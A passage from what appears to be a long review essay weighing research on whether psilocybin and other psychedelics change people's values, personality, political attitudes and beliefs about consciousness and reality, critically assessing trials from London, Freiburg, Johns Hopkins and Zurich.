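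On before-and-after questionnaires, the high-dose groups reported more gratitude, forgiveness, closeness to others and sense of meaning. The researchers list 23 measures on which at least one group differed from another at six months. The high-dose group with standard support differed from the low-dose group on 14 of them, and the high-dose group with high support differed on all 23, by an average of one standard deviation. That average overstates the effect because the list includes only measures that showed a difference.

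The results were less impressive on Schwartz's survey of values, one of the questionnaires used. Of his values, only tradition appears on the list. Relative to each person's average rating, it scored −1.58 in the low-dose group, −1.17 in the high-dose group with standard support, and −0.79 in the high-dose group with high support. Benevolence and universalism do not appear, even though the high-dose groups said their sessions had made them considerably more altruistic. Tradition, as Schwartz measures it, includes humility, moderation, religious faith and accepting one's lot, which is close to what the programme encouraged. Since no group had a low dose with high support, we can't tell how much of the rise the programme would have produced without the drug.

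These volunteers became more spiritual and rather more traditional. Most would probably have agreed in advance to become more spiritual, since they had answered an advertisement for it. It is harder to say whether they would have agreed to become more traditional.

### The King's College London trial

*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed placebo-controlled results on values, from a reanalysis of a safety trial at King's College London. COMPASS Pathways, which makes the psilocybin capsules used in the trial, paid for the trial. The 89 participants had no history of psychiatric illness, and 37% had taken psilocybin before. Thirty received a single 10 mg dose, 30 received 25 mg, and 29 received identical capsules of starch. They answered questionnaires eight days and 85 days after the dose.

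The values questionnaire was the Life Changes Inventory, which psychologists designed for people who had come close to death. Respondents rate how much each of its 50 items has changed for them, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). Across all items, the placebo group averaged about 0.1 at both follow-ups, and the two psilocybin groups averaged between 0.42 and 0.49. The table gives the difference between each psilocybin group and placebo, with brackets around figures too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

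| Subscale | 10 mg, day 8 | 10 mg, day 85 | 25 mg, day 8 | 25 mg, day 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-acceptance | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Appreciation for life | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Quest for meaning | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Concern for others | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Spirituality | 0.32 | 0.40 | (0.24) | 0.37 |
| Concern with social and planetary values | (0.11) | (0.13) | 0.17 | (0.13) |
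| Concern with worldly achievement | −0.20 | −0.25 | (−0.15) | (−0.10) |
| Appreciation of death | (0.12) | (0.18) | (0.10) | (0.22) |
| Religiousness | (−0.05) | (−0.04) | (0.03) | (0.03) |

The largest differences are in self-acceptance and appreciation for life, but neither is quite a value in the sense of something a person uses to rank options. Concern for others and concern with worldly achievement are closer to that. They moved in opposite directions, as Schwartz's circle predicts for benevolence and achievement, but the drop in worldly concern was small and clear only in the 10 mg group. Religiousness did not change, which suggests that people who had taken psilocybin were not simply answering "increased" to everything.

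None of the five personality traits differed significantly between the psilocybin and placebo groups at either follow-up. The volunteers were already unusually open, averaging 34.4 against a population norm of 26.5, which may have left little room for a rise. But Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues point out that volunteers in earlier studies had also scored high. Their own estimates don't rule out a modest effect. A week after 25 mg, openness was 1.2 points higher than in the placebo group (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 2.7). The 2011 result now looks fragile given these findings and those of the 2018 Johns Hopkins trial, in which openness rose only in the group with high support and the three groups did not differ significantly.

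### Oceanic boundlessness as a go-between

Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues also examined why some people reported more change than others. Five or six hours after taking the capsules, participants filled in a questionnaire about the experience. It included a score for oceanic boundlessness, which means feelings of unity, bliss and spiritual insight. Among those who had taken psilocybin, this score correlated at 0.51 with the overall change they reported at day 8 and at 0.31 with the change at day 85.

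They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. They first estimated how much psilocybin raises oceanic boundlessness (a), then how much more change people report for each extra point of oceanic boundlessness, comparing people who received the same treatment (b). The product a × b is the indirect effect, the part that passes through the experience. The direct effect is the rest of the difference between psilocybin and placebo.

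At day 8, the indirect effect was about half of the total effect for the 10 mg group and two-thirds for the 25 mg group. By day 85, these shares had fallen to about two-fifths and a half. The estimates are imprecise. For the 10 mg group at day 85, the confidence interval runs from a quarter of the estimated indirect effect to nearly twice the estimate. On individual subscales, oceanic boundlessness accounted for the whole difference in appreciation for life and quest for meaning at both follow-ups. Only at day 8 did it also account for the differences in concern for others and spirituality, and for part of the difference in self-acceptance. Hearing things differently during the session ("auditory alterations" on the questionnaire) accounted for the increase in social and planetary concern in the 25 mg group at day 8. This may be a real effect, but with so many tests, one or two odd results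 are likely by chance.

The analysis can't establish that feeling at one with the world makes people care more about it, because the researchers randomised the drug and not the experience. People who tend to describe things in glowing terms will rate both their psilocybin session and its effects on them highly, so the two ratings will correlate whether or not the experience caused the effects. Someone who felt boundless for three hours also knows she didn't get the starch placebo, and that knowledge may influence her ratings.

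### Change without a baseline

The Life Changes Inventory has no baseline, because on every item participants rate how much something has changed since the session. A score of 0.5 for concern for others is therefore a retrospective rating of change, with the usual weaknesses of such ratings, and not the difference between two measurements.

The placebo group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Subtracting the placebo group's answers would cancel the exaggeration if both groups exaggerated equally. But Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues think functional unblinding is very likely, and people who have just had an extraordinary experience have a reason to look for its effects that people given a starch placebo don't have.

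Participants also completed a scale of social responsibility and the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire before and after the dose, and neither showed any difference between the psilocybin and placebo groups. These scales overlap with the parts of the inventory about other people, and Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues say that the mismatch calls the inventory into question as a measure of change. Empathy is not identical to concern for others, so the results don't flatly contradict each other. Still, the before-and-after scales did not show the change in feelings about others that the inventory did.

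### The Freiburg survey

In *Changes in neuroticism and values after naturalistic use of psychedelics and MDMA*, Calder, Diehl and colleagues (2026) at the University of Freiburg in Switzerland recruited people online who were already planning to take a psychedelic or MDMA (ecstasy) within three months. Participants rated the importance of twelve areas of life, such as work, family, friendship and art, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). They gave these ratings before taking the drug, then again one week and four weeks after. The advertisements said only that the study was about how psychedelics affect people, so participants had not signed up expecting questions about values.

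One week after the experience, four of the twelve ratings had risen: spirituality by 1.04 points, family by 0.80, citizenship and community life by 0.68, and marriage and intimate relationships by 0.57. At four weeks, only family was still significantly above its starting point, by 0.57 points. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.0 points, so the lasting rise could be substantial or almost nothing. Ratings of environmental issues, art and physical self-care didn't change significantly at any point, although the researchers thought, from earlier studies, that they might.

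The survey also has serious weaknesses. Of the 96 people who answered the first two questionnaires, 74 answered at one week and 58 at four weeks, so two in five had dropped out by the end. Those who left resembled those who stayed in age, drug, dose and how good the experience had been, but there is no data on their values afterwards. About a fifth of the people who answered at one week had taken MDMA, which is not a classic psychedelic. Half had taken psychedelics or MDMA at least 12 times before.

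The most important weakness is the lack of a control group. People often take a psychedelic on holiday, with friends or at a turning point in their lives, and any of these might make family seem more important for a week. The researchers also found that, for all twelve values, people who started with a low rating were more likely to raise it. Random fluctuation alone would produce this pattern, since someone who gives an unusually low answer once tends to give a more typical one next time.

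By contrast, neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious, ashamed or miserable under stress) hadn't changed at one week but had dropped by 2.64 points at four weeks, mostly because people felt less tense and less ashamed. A drop like this is hard to interpret without a control group, because personality scores can evidently drift by a couple of points over a few months for reasons unrelated to a drug. In the London trial, which used the same questionnaire, neuroticism had risen by about two points by day 85 in both the 10 mg group and the group given a starch placebo, and conscientiousness had fallen significantly in the placebo group.

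Calder and colleagues asked participants why they were taking the drug, and 45% said they wanted a spiritual experience. But wanting one did not predict a rise in the importance of spirituality, and wanting to connect with others did not predict a rise in social values. If people change their values by choosing changes they approve of, we might expect their hopes to be related to how their values changed. The survey was too small to rule out such a relationship, and many participants may not have been thinking about changing their values at all, since the most common reasons for taking the drug included enjoying the sensations.

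### Why the two studies give different pictures

The changes reported in London were as large after twelve weeks as after one, but most of those reported in Freiburg had faded within a month. The results probably differ partly because the two studies measured different things.

Suppose a woman rates family at 7 before taking psilocybin, at 8 a week later, and at 7 again after a month. The Freiburg method would record a rise that didn't last. If the London researchers asked her after three months whether she had become more concerned for others since the session, she might remember the week when she rang her brother every evening, and say yes. Her answer would be wrong, even though it was based on something that really happened. Her belief that the session changed her can last for years after the change has gone, and each retelling may strengthen it.

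The retrospective method can also detect changes that a comparison of before and after ratings would miss. Someone who already rates family at 10 on the Freiburg scale can't go any higher, but he can still say that his family matters more to him than before. A person's standards may also shift. After a powerful experience, he may decide that what he used to call an 8 was closer to a 5, and give another 8 that now means more. The difference between the two ratings would then be zero, even though the value had become more important to him.

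The Freiburg participants also had far more experience with psychedelics. If earlier trips had already shifted their values permanently, one more might have had little effect. However, Calder and colleagues found no relationship between the number of previous experiences and the amount of change.

A controlled study that measures people before and after, and also asks them in retrospect how they changed, provides a better test. The London trial did this for concern about others and found a difference only on the retrospective measure. The 2018 Johns Hopkins trial found large retrospective effects on altruism, but benevolence and universalism were not among the measures that differed. It did find lasting before-and-after gains in gratitude, forgiveness and sense of meaning. Some retrospective reports therefore reflect real change, but they seem to exaggerate changes in values more than changes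 in mood or outlook.

In the London trial, people who took psilocybin still credited it with changes twelve weeks later, and did so much more than people who took a placebo. In the Freiburg survey, most of the ratings that rose had returned to about their starting level within four weeks. The survey can't show that the drug raised them, or whether the rise for family lasted beyond the month.

### Dose, setting and illness

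Dose doesn't explain much here. In the London trial, 25 mg had no greater effect than 10 mg on any measure at either follow-up. But the trial had thirty people in each group, so it could have missed a modest difference, and 10 mg is itself enough to produce pronounced effects.

*Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin* (Smigielski, Kometer and colleagues, 2019) describes a Zurich study that found larger changes with a dose between those two. The researchers gave 39 experienced Buddhist meditators either psilocybin (about 22 mg on average) or an inert placebo on the fourth day of a silent five-day retreat. Four months later, on a revised version of the inventory used in London, the psilocybin group scored 0.75 and the placebo group 0.19, a gap of 0.56 compared with just under 0.4 in London at twelve weeks. The clearest differences were again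 in self-acceptance, appreciation for life and sense of purpose, along with appreciation of death. Concern for others rose and worldly concern fell, but neither difference quite reached significance.

The retreat setting may have made the experience more intense. The meditators scored 86% of the maximum for bliss and 70% for unity, whereas people in an earlier experiment who took the same dose and did a simple psychological task scored 48% and 40%. But the two groups also differed in training. The 2018 Johns Hopkins trial is better evidence that setting matters, because it randomly assigned people to high or standard support. At the same doses, those who had more support attributed more altruism to their sessions, and people who knew them saw more improvement.

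A retreat alone doesn't seem to have as much effect as a retreat with psychedelics. In *Meditating on psychedelics*, a placebo-controlled study of DMT and harmine at a mindfulness retreat, participants who received the drugs rated their experience a month later as more meaningful and more beneficial to their wellbeing than those who received a placebo. These ratings were also retrospective, so they are open to the same doubts as the London results.

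People who take psilocybin outside research settings describe it in more moderate terms than trial participants do. Nayak, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health*, surveyed people who took it on their own initiative. Two to four weeks later, 30% of about 1,180 respondents ranked the experience among the ten most meaningful of their lives. In both high-dose groups of the 2018 trial, 84% ranked theirs among the top five. *Connectedness as a candidate pathway linking psilocybin retreat experiences to sustained wellbeing* reports that the link between mystical experience and later benefit also appears to be weaker outside clinical trials. Some of the difference between settings must come from who volunteers, since people who answer an advertisement about their spiritual lives are more likely to find a drug spiritually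 important.

Results from Basel support the same conclusion. Schmid and Liechti (2018), in *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*, followed healthy volunteers for a year after a single dose of LSD. Ratings of mystical experience were lower than at Johns Hopkins, but they were also lower in the control condition, and a difference between the drugs can't explain that. Only about one in eight people who took 200 micrograms of LSD in Basel had a full mystical experience, compared with about six in ten at high doses in the 2018 Johns Hopkins trial. The Basel volunteers still reported becoming more altruistic, so people can report such changes without having a full mystical experience.

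Whether participants were ill matters mainly for the personality results. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues cite studies of people with treatment-resistant depression whose neuroticism, extraversion and openness moved towards normal levels after psilocybin. Calder and colleagues cite similar drops in neuroticism, lasting several months, among patients with depression or alcohol use disorder. They also cite two meta-analyses of controlled studies that found no overall effect of psychedelics on neuroticism. These findings are compatible if psilocybin relieves depression and neuroticism falls as people recover. A depressed man who agrees that he often feels worthless will score high on neuroticism, and his score will fall when the depression lifts, even if his underlying temperament hasn't changed.

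Neuroticism fell among participants in the Freiburg survey although they reported no current psychiatric illness, but it fell most in those who started with the highest scores. Healthy people in London and Zurich said that their values had changed, which illness can't explain. Setting and the choice of participants seem to explain more of the variation between studies than dose or illness do, and how researchers asked the question may matter as much as either.

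### What other people noticed, and what participants did

None of these studies had participants make a choice that tested their values. Researchers could have asked them, at little cost, to divide money with a stranger before and after the drug, as in the experiment on cooperation that Schwartz describes. The London researchers gave participants a task a week after the dose, but it tested how quickly they could adapt to a changed rule, and the groups performed about equally well.

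Some studies surveyed people who knew the participants. In Zurich, each meditator nominated someone close to them, and 37 of these people completed the same inventory of changes four months after the retreat. They reported a similar but weaker pattern, with clear differences between the groups only for self-acceptance and sense of purpose. Someone close to a meditator can probably tell whether the meditator has become kinder to them, but may know about greater self-acceptance only if the meditator mentions it.

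The 2018 Johns Hopkins trial included a stronger version of this check, because interviewers also questioned observers before the sessions. Each participant named three friends, relatives or colleagues, who were interviewed by telephone at the start and again after the sessions. They rated the participant on 13 qualities, including patience, compassion and expressions of anger, from 1 to 10. By six months, the total score had improved by 3.2 points in the low-dose group, 5.4 in the high-dose group with standard support, and 9.2 in the high-dose group with high support. Even the largest improvement averaged only about 0.7 of a point per quality. The difference between high and low doses with standard support was not statistically significant, so the ratings provide no firm evidence that psilocybin changed people's conduct without the extra support. Interviewers also reminded observers of their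 earlier ratings, which may have encouraged them to look for progress.

The researchers then tested whether spiritual practice or mystical experience better predicted each of 19 outcomes. When they controlled for practice, mystical experience still predicted 18 of them, including how spiritual the participants seemed to someone who knew them well. The exception was the observers' rating of behaviour and attitudes. Differences in practice accounted for 25% of the variation in that rating, and mystical experience added another 3%, which could have been chance. This hints that the behaviour and attitudes friends notice depend more on what a person does in the months after a session than on how the session felt, although people who keep up a daily practice might have improved anyway.

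With standard support, the high-dose group meditated no more than the low-dose group. Both averaged 10 minutes a day, even though the high-dose group said their sessions had made them much more spiritual. Only the group with extra support meditated for longer. These figures are participants' own estimates, but meditation time is at least something they could count.

Patients show more signs of changed behaviour. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues cite interviews in which almost half of a group with treatment-resistant depression reported major changes in diet, smoking, drinking or other habits. Calder and colleagues describe a trial of psilocybin for people trying to give up smoking. Most succeeded, and some said that they had reconnected with their core values. The participants had volunteered in order to quit, so their earlier selves would have welcomed the result. Quitting changed their behaviour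 but need not have changed their values, because a smoker who joins such a trial already cares more about his health than about cigarettes and has so far failed to act on it.

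## Political attitudes and beliefs about reality after psychedelics

A change in someone's beliefs can change what they do even if their terminal values stay the same. Suppose Maya hates to cause suffering, but sprays insecticide whenever ants get into her kitchen. Then she takes psilocybin, watches some ants for an hour, and becomes convinced that they can suffer. She throws the spray away, even though she cares about suffering no more than she did before.

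The definition of value preservation allows for differences due to better information, but it's debatable whether Maya has better information. If she had read about experiments on pain in insects, her earlier self could have checked the reasoning. Her afternoon in the garden gave her a strong conviction, but perhaps no new evidence about ants. If the conviction is false, she will serve her old values less well, and her earlier self would have had a reason to object. People who want to keep acting on their present values therefore also need to avoid forming false beliefs.

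Political attitudes mix values with beliefs. One man may want longer prison sentences because he values order, and another because he believes they deter burglars. If either changes his mind, a questionnaire will record the same change.

### Authoritarian attitudes

Several studies of psychedelics have measured authoritarianism with the same five statements. Two of them are that schools should teach children to obey authority and that people should always obey the law, even when a particular law is wrong. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their score is their average rating.

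*Increased nature relatedness and decreased authoritarian political views after psilocybin* (Lyons and Carhart-Harris, 2018) reported a fall in this score among seven men whose depression had not improved on at least two antidepressants. The men knew they were taking psilocybin. They took 10 mg and then 25 mg a week later, with psychological support. Their average score dropped from 2.89 to 2.43 a week after the second dose, and was 2.27 after 7 to 12 months. Seven healthy people who received no treatment scored 2.40 at the start and barely changed.

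This is weak evidence. The result at one week was statistically significant (p = 0.039) only on a one-tailed test, which counts only change in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Six men remained at the later follow-up, and the result was not significant even on a one-tailed test. The men also started out more authoritarian than the healthy group and ended up close to it, as we might expect if depression had made them more authoritarian and recovery reversed this. Lyons and Carhart-Harris raise this possibility, though they found no correlation between the changes in authoritarianism and in depression. They also note that the caring treatment, rather than the drug, may have caused the change.

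Both of them later worked on a larger test. Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, put the same five statements to people in three studies:

- An online survey followed people who were planning to take a psychedelic on their own initiative. Of the 629 who answered beforehand, 269 answered two weeks after the experience and 180 after four weeks.
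- Twenty-eight healthy volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic received 1 mg of psilocybin, too little to produce a psychedelic experience, and 25 mg four weeks later.
- A randomised trial compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a common antidepressant, in 59 people with depression. The psilocybin group took 25 mg twice. The escitalopram group took the antidepressant daily for six weeks and had two sessions with 1 mg of psilocybin.

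None of the three found a significant change.

| Group | People | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed men in the 2018 study | 7 | 2.89 | 2.43 (one week) |
| Online survey | 269 | 1.87 | 1.79 (two weeks) |
| Healthy volunteers, 25 mg | 28 | 2.09 | 1.96 (four weeks) |
| Depressed patients, psilocybin | 30 | 2.24 | 2.21 (six weeks from the start) |
| Depressed patients, escitalopram | 29 | 2.18 | 2.12 (six weeks from the start) |

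Simonsson and colleagues note that all their groups started with lower scores than the men in the 2018 study, so their scores may have had little room to fall. This explanation is reasonable for the survey, where the average respondent already disagreed with most of the statements. It is less convincing for the depressed patients who took psilocybin, whose scores could have fallen by more than a point. Their average fell by 0.03, and given how much the individual changes varied, a true fall of more than about 0.2 is unlikely. Chance probably explains much of the 0.46 drop in 2018.

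Only the healthy volunteers showed any hint of an effect. Their scores were lowest after the 25 mg dose, and the test for any change over the whole study narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061). But they all took the large dose second, so their scores may have drifted down as they answered the same questions for the fourth and fifth time.

Few people in these studies are likely to have been committed authoritarians. The results are good evidence that psilocybin doesn't reliably make fairly liberal people more liberal, but we can't infer much from them about how it would affect someone who scored 4.5.

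### Physicalism, idealism and panpsychism

Some people change their view of what the world is made of after a psychedelic experience. Physicalism, also called materialism, holds that reality is fundamentally physical and that physical processes produce minds. Idealism holds that reality is fundamentally mental and that physical things derive from mind or consciousness. Panpsychism holds that consciousness is a basic feature of everything, including stones. Dualism holds that mind and matter are two separate kinds of thing.

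These views can affect what people do. A physicalist and a dualist who both want to live as long as possible may disagree about whether death is the end, and so about which risks are worth taking.

Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people who were about to attend a psychedelic ceremony or other guided session. They combined nine statements into a score for non-physicalist beliefs, including "The physical world is an illusion generated by consciousness or the mind." Among the 122 people in the before-and-after analysis, the score rose by 0.33 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. It rose more among the 53 who had never taken a psychedelic, by 0.73 at six months. Belief in fate also increased at first, but across the whole group the increase had faded by six months.

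They then looked for the same shift in the randomised trial comparing psilocybin with escitalopram that Simonsson and colleagues later used. Non-physicalist beliefs rose by 0.45 standard deviations in the psilocybin group and by a non-significant 0.2 in the escitalopram group. The difference between the groups was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.041), but would not have been on a two-tailed one. Expectation may also have contributed, because most patients could probably tell whether they had taken 25 mg of psilocybin or 1 mg, and many people expect psychedelics to be spiritual. If the shift is real, these patients changed their views about reality but not their views about obedience and punishment.

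*Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status* (Nayak, White and colleagues, 2024) found almost no such shift. The data came from the large online survey of psilocybin users that also asked how meaningful people found the experience. Its advertisements didn't mention beliefs. Participants rated their agreement with statements of materialism, idealism and dualism from −3 to 3, and none of the average ratings had changed significantly two to three months after they took psilocybin. Materialism went from −1.07 to −1.05. The proportion who called themselves non-believers went from 24.4% to 25.4%, and believers from 46.1% to 46.6%. Belief in determinism, the view that everything had to happen as it did, rose slightly.

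The two surveys differed in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Timmermann and colleagues | Nayak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | ceremonies and guided sessions | mostly informal, 2–4% in ceremonies |
| Taking a psychedelic for the first time | 43% | 13–14% |
| Measure | a score from nine statements | single statements |
| People in the main analysis | 122 | 623 |

First-time use probably explains part of it, since people who have taken psychedelics many times may already have changed their minds. In the survey by Nayak and colleagues, materialism did fall among first-timers, by 0.27 standard deviations, although this result was exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests. But they showed no clear move towards religion. The proportion who called themselves non-believers went from 26% to 28%, and believers from 33% to 34%.

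The questionnaires also covered different beliefs. Several of the nine statements are about other realms and supernatural events, which the later survey left out. A person can come to believe that she visited another dimension without forming an opinion on whether matter derives from mind.

The effect of setting is harder to judge. Nayak and colleagues found no sign that people who took psilocybin in a ceremony changed more, but that group was only about 12 to 25 people (2–4% of the sample), too few to settle the question. Both surveys also lost most of their participants and had no control group. In the larger one, only 657 of the 7,989 people who enrolled were still answering at the end, and those who had lost or found a faith may have been more or less likely than others to stay.

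The survey method also makes a large difference. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, advertised as a study of belief change, people looked back on a psychedelic experience and rated their beliefs before and after it. The proportion of non-believers fell from 36% to 13%. Nayak and colleagues compared the two surveys and noticed that people who answered before taking psilocybin gave ratings much like those the earlier respondents gave for their beliefs after the experience. People looking back may have underestimated how much they believed before the experience, or the advertisement may have attracted those who had changed most.

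### Consciousness in animals and plants

Participants in the prospective survey did become more inclined to think that other living things are conscious. On the scale from −3 to 3, average agreement that some insects can have conscious experience rose from 0.85 to 1.38 over two to three months. Agreement rose from 0.67 to 1.11 for fungi and from 0.64 to 0.95 for plants. These ratings come from 255 people, because the researchers added the questions after the survey had begun.

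An earlier retrospective survey found a change in the same direction. Nayak and Griffiths (2022), in *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, surveyed 1,606 people who said that a psychedelic had changed their beliefs. The share who attributed consciousness to insects rose from 33% before the experience to 57% after it.

This change may be the most likely to affect behaviour, because many people already think it is wrong to hurt anything that can feel. If they come to see insects as conscious, they have a reason to treat a great many creatures differently. Neither survey recorded whether anyone did, so the example of Maya and her insecticide remains hypothetical. The shift also falls short of panpsychism, since most participants still disagreed that rocks are conscious.

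### Beliefs and wellbeing

In the ceremony survey, people who moved further from physicalism also tended to report larger gains in wellbeing. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics and wellbeing* (Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern, 2024) examined which beliefs might be responsible. The researchers asked people who had taken psychedelics to rate 42 statements about reality, and analysed 629 sets of answers. More frequent users agreed somewhat more with a group of statements labelled idealism, and people who agreed with those statements reported slightly higher wellbeing. Neither materialism nor non-physicalist beliefs in general linked psychedelic use to wellbeing in this way.

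The link is very small. A difference of one standard deviation in how often people used psychedelics corresponded, through idealism, to a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing. All the answers came from a single survey, so happier people may be drawn to idealism, or idealists may be drawn to psychedelics. The statements used to measure idealism also included "Love is the fundamental nature of reality" and the dualist claim that mind can exist independently of the physical, so agreement may reflect a loosely spiritual outlook rather than idealism as philosophers understand it.

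Even a strong link would not make idealism true. A patient who valued the truth more than her own comfort might not want a belief that made her happier if she had no good reason to think it was true. She may not need such a belief, either. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* (Cheung and Yaden, 2024) cites the philosopher Chris Letheby's argument that changes in beliefs about reality are a side effect of psychedelic therapy, and that patients can benefit without them.

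### Do psychedelics amplify the surroundings?

Simonsson and colleagues suggest that psychedelics may amplify the influence of people's social and political surroundings before, during and after the experience, rather than push everyone in the same political direction. The same dose could make one person more liberal at a peace camp and another more authoritarian at a fascist rally. Timmermann and colleagues discuss a related theory that psychedelics temporarily loosen people's most general assumptions, making them easier to revise. Something else would then have to determine what replaces those assumptions.

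Experiments with LSD provide some support. In *LSD enhances suggestibility in healthy volunteers*, Carhart-Harris, Kaelen and colleagues asked ten people to imagine, for example, that an outstretched arm was growing heavier or that they were drinking cool water. The volunteers felt the suggested effects more strongly after LSD than after a placebo. But feeling a suggested sensation is very different from adopting someone else's political views.

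A second experiment came closer to measuring social influence. In *LSD-induced increases in social adaptation to opinions similar to one's own*, Duerler, Schilbach and colleagues (2020) had 24 volunteers rate pictures for beauty, see how a group had rated them, and rate them again. Each volunteer did this on placebo, on 100 micrograms of LSD, and on LSD after taking a drug that blocks the serotonin 2A receptor. Compared with placebo, LSD made volunteers move further towards the group's rating when it was already close to their own, but made no significant difference when the group disagreed strongly. The experiment measured opinions about pictures while the drug was active, and nobody knows whether the effect extends to moral views or lasts until the next day.

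In the ceremony survey, people who felt more emotionally in step with the other participants during the session tended to move further from physicalism, and the strength of this relationship depended on how prone they were to go along with their peers. Those who had identified with the group beforehand felt more in step with it. This looks like people absorbing one another's beliefs, but Timmermann and colleagues didn't measure what the other participants or the organisers believed. An intense shared experience might push people away from physicalism regardless of what the others believed.

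Anthropologists have described the process more closely. *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission* follows a man called Adrien through psychedelic rituals at the Takiwasi centre. His experiences and his understanding of them gradually came to reflect what the people in charge said and did. *Moral Psychopharmacology Needs Moral Inquiry* contrasts members of the American counterculture, who took psychedelics to free themselves from their society, with young Huichol people, who ate peyote to become full members of theirs. It also mentions Amazonian societies that used psychedelics to prepare for violent conflict with other groups.

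Pace and Devenot (2021), in *Right-Wing Psychedelia*, make the most detailed argument about psychedelics and political views. They call psychedelics "politically pluripotent", meaning the drugs can contribute to a shift in any political direction. They argue that a destabilising experience, such as a bereavement or a powerful trip, can lead people to question their whole outlook, and that the community around them then influences what they come to believe. Their examples include a neo-Nazi group that took LSD together in a ritual. They also cite an analysis of online accounts by 75 neo-Nazis of how they came to their views. Four said LSD had been fundamental, one of whom had watched Hitler's speeches while on the drug.

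These cases show that psychedelics don't always make people more tolerant, but they can't show how often the opposite happens. The man who watched the speeches had been interested in Nazism since childhood and might have become a Nazi without LSD. Pace and Devenot are more persuasive that the feeling of connection many people report need not make their politics gentler. The depressed men in the 2018 study felt closer to nature after psilocybin, but some Nazis also wrote of reuniting humanity with nature, and believed that nature justified a hierarchy of races.

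The amplifier hypothesis is difficult to test because it can explain almost any result. If attitudes change, the surroundings could have pushed them, and if the average stays the same, different surroundings may have pushed people in opposite directions. In the second case, though, people's scores should become more spread out. The data from Simonsson and colleagues show little sign of this. In the online survey, the standard deviation of authoritarianism scores was 0.61 before the experience and 0.60 four weeks after. Among depressed patients who took psilocybin, it fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Individual patients' scores also changed about as much on escitalopram as on psilocybin.

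A defender of the hypothesis could reply that nobody in these studies talked about politics during the sessions, so the drug had nothing to amplify. This may be right, but Simonsson and colleagues couldn't check because they collected no data on the surroundings. A proper test would randomly assign people to different surroundings, give half of each group a psychedelic and the other half a placebo, and see whether the surroundings had a larger effect on those who took the drug. Until someone runs such a test, the hypothesis is plausible but largely unproven.

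### Choosing the direction

If surroundings do influence the change, someone who wants a particular result should choose her company as carefully as her dose. Hoping for that result may not be enough, since people in the Freiburg survey who took a drug seeking a spiritual experience were no more likely than others to place a higher value on spirituality afterwards.

The picture-rating experiment suggests, very tentatively, that a woman who wants to become more generous would learn most from people slightly ahead of her, such as friends who give away a little more than she does, rather than from monks who own nothing. The same effect could be dangerous if she kept returning to a group whose views were always slightly more extreme than her own, because each step would be small enough to accept, as with Gandhi's series of pills.

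She would also choose her surroundings by her present values, so a drug that amplified them might mostly entrench what she already believed. That would suit someone who only wanted to preserve her values, but it would be less helpful if she suspected that some of them were wrong. The man who watched Hitler's speeches while on LSD had chosen those surroundings himself.

Some influences on a person's beliefs will be outside her control. For example, a guide with strong views about spirits or the afterlife may convey them without meaning to. Cheung and Yaden argue that clinicians should not try to influence patients' beliefs about reality, and that even offering a list of philosophical positions could enlarge an otherwise small change. Matvey and Kelley (2022), in *Ethics of Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy*, recommend epistemic humility, meaning treating any view about the ultimate nature of reality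 as uncertain. A person could prepare by asking about the guide's beliefs and writing down her own, along with what evidence would change them.

Afterwards, she could check any new conviction against that evidence before acting on it. Maya could put the insecticide away for a week and read about pain in insects. If the research supported what she felt in the garden, her earlier self would have little reason to object.

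## People who say a psychedelic returned them to their own values

More than a year after taking psilocybin to help her stop smoking, a woman said, "I don't think I changed my values, just remembered more of them." She may have been right, but someone who had acquired entirely new values might sincerely say the same thing.

### The smokers

She was one of 15 people in a pilot trial at Johns Hopkins University. According to a systematic review, *Therapeutic effect of psilocybin in addiction*, volunteers had to smoke at least ten cigarettes a day, want to quit, and have tried and failed several times. They attended four weekly counselling meetings, where they learned a short meditation and wrote a statement about quitting. They took a moderate dose of psilocybin on their quit date, a higher dose about two weeks later, and an optional third dose after that. The trial had no control group. Biological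 tests confirmed that 12 of the 15 (80%) weren't smoking after six months, 10 (67%) after a year, and 9 (60%) after an average of 30 months.

Noorani, Garcia-Romeu and colleagues (2018), in *Psychedelic therapy for smoking cessation*, interviewed 12 of them at that last follow-up. An interviewer they had never met asked them 43 questions in the room where they had taken the drug, a setting chosen partly to help them recall the experience. The three people who declined had all failed to quit or relapsed within a year, so the interviews over-represent people who quit successfully.

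Seven of the 12 said psilocybin had shown them something about who they were. The woman who remembered her values had seen a brightly coloured vine rise above an image of herself hunched over a cigarette, and had concluded that she was really the vine. Five people, including her, spoke of returning to core values that had faded, such as health, taking breaks and enjoying simple things. Another of the five said she had learned nothing new and was going back to a time "when I probably was a better person". She now volunteered for a literacy council and an environmental group, and had bought 15 books of poetry, which she hadn't done for years.

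Four of these five never lapsed, and the fifth didn't smoke for more than three years, until after her brother's death. Only three of the other seven had no lapses. But the numbers are tiny, and people who have stayed off cigarettes for two years have more reason to see quitting as a return to themselves. Feeling certain about one's real self also didn't always prevent a relapse. One man ended his second session feeling that he had come out of a cocoon and was showing the world who he really was. About a month later he was smoking again, and he continued for nearly three years.

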